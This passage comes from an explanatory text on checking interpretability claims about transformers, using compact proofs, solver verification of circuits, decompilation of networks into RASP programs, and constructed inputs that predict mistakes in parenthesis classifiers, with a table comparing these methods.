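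The main obstacle is noise with no known structure. In the maximum-finding transformers, approximating several matrices separately introduces a small error in each. The combined error stays small in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst way the errors could combine, so the resulting bound can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small. They had also not tried the method on transformers with MLPs or layer normalisation, which are standard in language models.

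### Checking a circuit with a solver

A solver is a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exists. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses solvers in three settings to look for inputs that contradict a claim about a circuit.

| Setting | What the solver checks | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | The circuit itself | Behaviour on inputs outside the stated set |
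| Surrogate | A simpler network trained to imitate the circuit | Anything about the circuit where its imitation is inexact or unchecked |
| Verified distillation | A modified network in which a short program replaces the attention mechanism | How the original network does the task |

The claims are that the circuit gives the same answers as a symbolic program, ignores irrelevant changes to the input, needs each of its edges for at least one input, and gives the same answer after small changes to the final residual stream. Running the circuit on every listed input would be enough to check the first claim, but running examples could not verify the last, because it covers infinitely many possible changes.

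Somani verified all four properties directly for circuits that choose a matching closing quotation mark or bracket in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. Each task had only 128 inputs. Agreement on examples isn't enough to verify a program. In the surrogate approach, a proposed program for quotation marks matched every example used to fit or select it, but the solver found that it chose a double quotation mark for the sequence `! " !`, where the circuit chose a single one.

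A model the size of GPT-2 Small was much harder. After replacing its activation functions and removing layer normalisation, Somani searched for small circuits that were always right. The best one for quotation marks had 17 edges and got 511 of 512 new prompts right. The one for brackets got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could check, in which a short program replaces a head's attention mechanism. The final circuit for quotation marks has three edges and satisfies all four properties on 1,280 listed prompts. The full check took 67 seconds.

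The guarantee applies only to the modified model and those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside them. The guarantee also doesn't show that the model depends on this circuit alone. Before the modification, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with the two relevant heads set to zero, so it already had another way to get the answer.

### Recovering a program from the weights

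The RASP language offers a way to get a complete algorithm from a trained network. Its "select" operation determines how much each position draws on the others, "aggregate" combines information accordingly, and elementwise operations correspond to MLPs.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turn a trained transformer into a program, the reverse of compiling a program into a transformer. They first rewrite the transformer in a version of RASP, with a variable for each path through the network. This program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer if layer normalisation behaves like a fixed linear operation. It is usually far too long to read, so they remove the parts that have little causal effect and replace the remaining learned operations with simple standard ones where possible. They accept the simplified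 program if its predictions match the transformer's at every position that counts on at least 90% of inputs.

For finding the most frequent character in a string, the initial program for a four-layer transformer had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. The team also recovered programs for copying and sorting.

Huang and colleagues recovered programs only for problems on which a transformer could handle inputs longer than those in its training data. They trained on lengths up to about 50 and tested up to 150. They recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages on which a transformer generalised to the longer inputs, but for none of the three tasks and three languages on which no transformer did. This fits the idea that networks generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program, though the other five of those 14 languages show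 that generalisation doesn't guarantee a readable result.

One of the recovered programs is close to the parenthesis account. It comes from a transformer that reads nested parentheses, at most four levels deep, and predicts which symbols may come next. The program averages over everything so far to get the shares of open parentheses, close parentheses and the begin marker. There is only one begin marker, so its share reveals the length, and the program can recover the depth from proportions:

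$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{share of open} - \text{share of close}}{\text{share of begin marker}}$$

After `(()`, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the depth is 1. The program allows another open parenthesis if the depth is below 4, a close parenthesis if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is 0.

A program like this applies to strings of any length, while a circuit usually describes a fixed set of positions. But the 90% threshold allows some errors, and transformers trained from different random weights can yield different programs for the same task. The method also assumes a GPT-2-style transformer, whose heads can't read from later positions, so it would need changes before it could work on Redwood's parenthesis classifier.

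### Predicting the model's mistakes

A researcher can also use the proposed algorithm to construct inputs that the network should get wrong. Testing them requires no access to the network's internals. If the network makes a predicted mistake that nobody would otherwise expect, that is strong evidence for the algorithm.

The parenthesis account predicts no mistakes if the algorithm's tests are exact, because Redwood's team proved that the adjusted algorithm classifies every string correctly, so any mistakes would have to come from imprecise thresholds. Head 0.0's signal of a horizon failure depends on how far the proportion of open parentheses rises above one half, so the network should be most likely to miss failures where the proportion is only slightly above one half.

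Two unbalanced strings of 40 parentheses can both pass the count( test, fail the horizon test at exactly one position, and end in a close parenthesis.

| String | Where it fails | Proportion there | Strength of the signal, 2*p* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` followed by 18 copies of `()` | Position 4 | 19/37 ≈ 0.514 | 0.027 |
| 17 copies of `()` followed by `())(()` | Position 38 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.333 |

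The signal is about one twelfth as strong in the first string as in the second, and head 0.0's attention to the earlier parentheses weakens it further. If the account is right, the classifier should be more likely to accept the first string as balanced, or at least less confident in rejecting it. If head 2.1 registers only the last parenthesis, it should treat the two strings alike.

These strings are an illustration, not a published result. A proper test would use many such pairs and fix the predictions before running the classifier. Even then, a failed prediction wouldn't show which part of the account was wrong. For example, the classifier might reject the first string because of the path through head 1.1, which the account omits. A successful prediction wouldn't establish the mechanism either, as the study of 270 bracket classifiers showed.

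### Choosing a test

| Claim to defend | Suitable test | Main assumptions | Networks it has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's performance depends only on the named variables and connections | Causal scrubbing | The data contain enough matching inputs, and average loss captures the behaviour | GPT-2 Small, with mediocre results; better results on networks with two or three layers |
| Changing a variable changes the answer as the algorithm implies | Interchange interventions | The researcher has found where the network carries the variable, using a restricted translation | Transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another |
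| Each internal step matches the algorithm | The four axioms | Suitable translations in both directions, and a rule for which values count as equal | A two-layer transformer with five heads |
| Accuracy is at least a certain value over the whole input distribution | Compact proof | The unexplained errors stay small even in the worst case | A one-layer transformer with one head and no MLP |
| A circuit gives the specified answer on every listed input | Solver | The list covers the inputs that matter, and the solver can handle the circuit | About 8,000 parameters directly; the size of GPT-2 Small after modification |
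| A short program reproduces the network's behaviour at many input lengths | RASP recovery | Layer normalisation is nearly linear, and the network has learned a short program | Transformers with up to four layers and four heads per layer |
| The account predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Constructed inputs | Rival accounts make different predictions | Small bracket classifiers, using attention patterns rather than a full algorithm |
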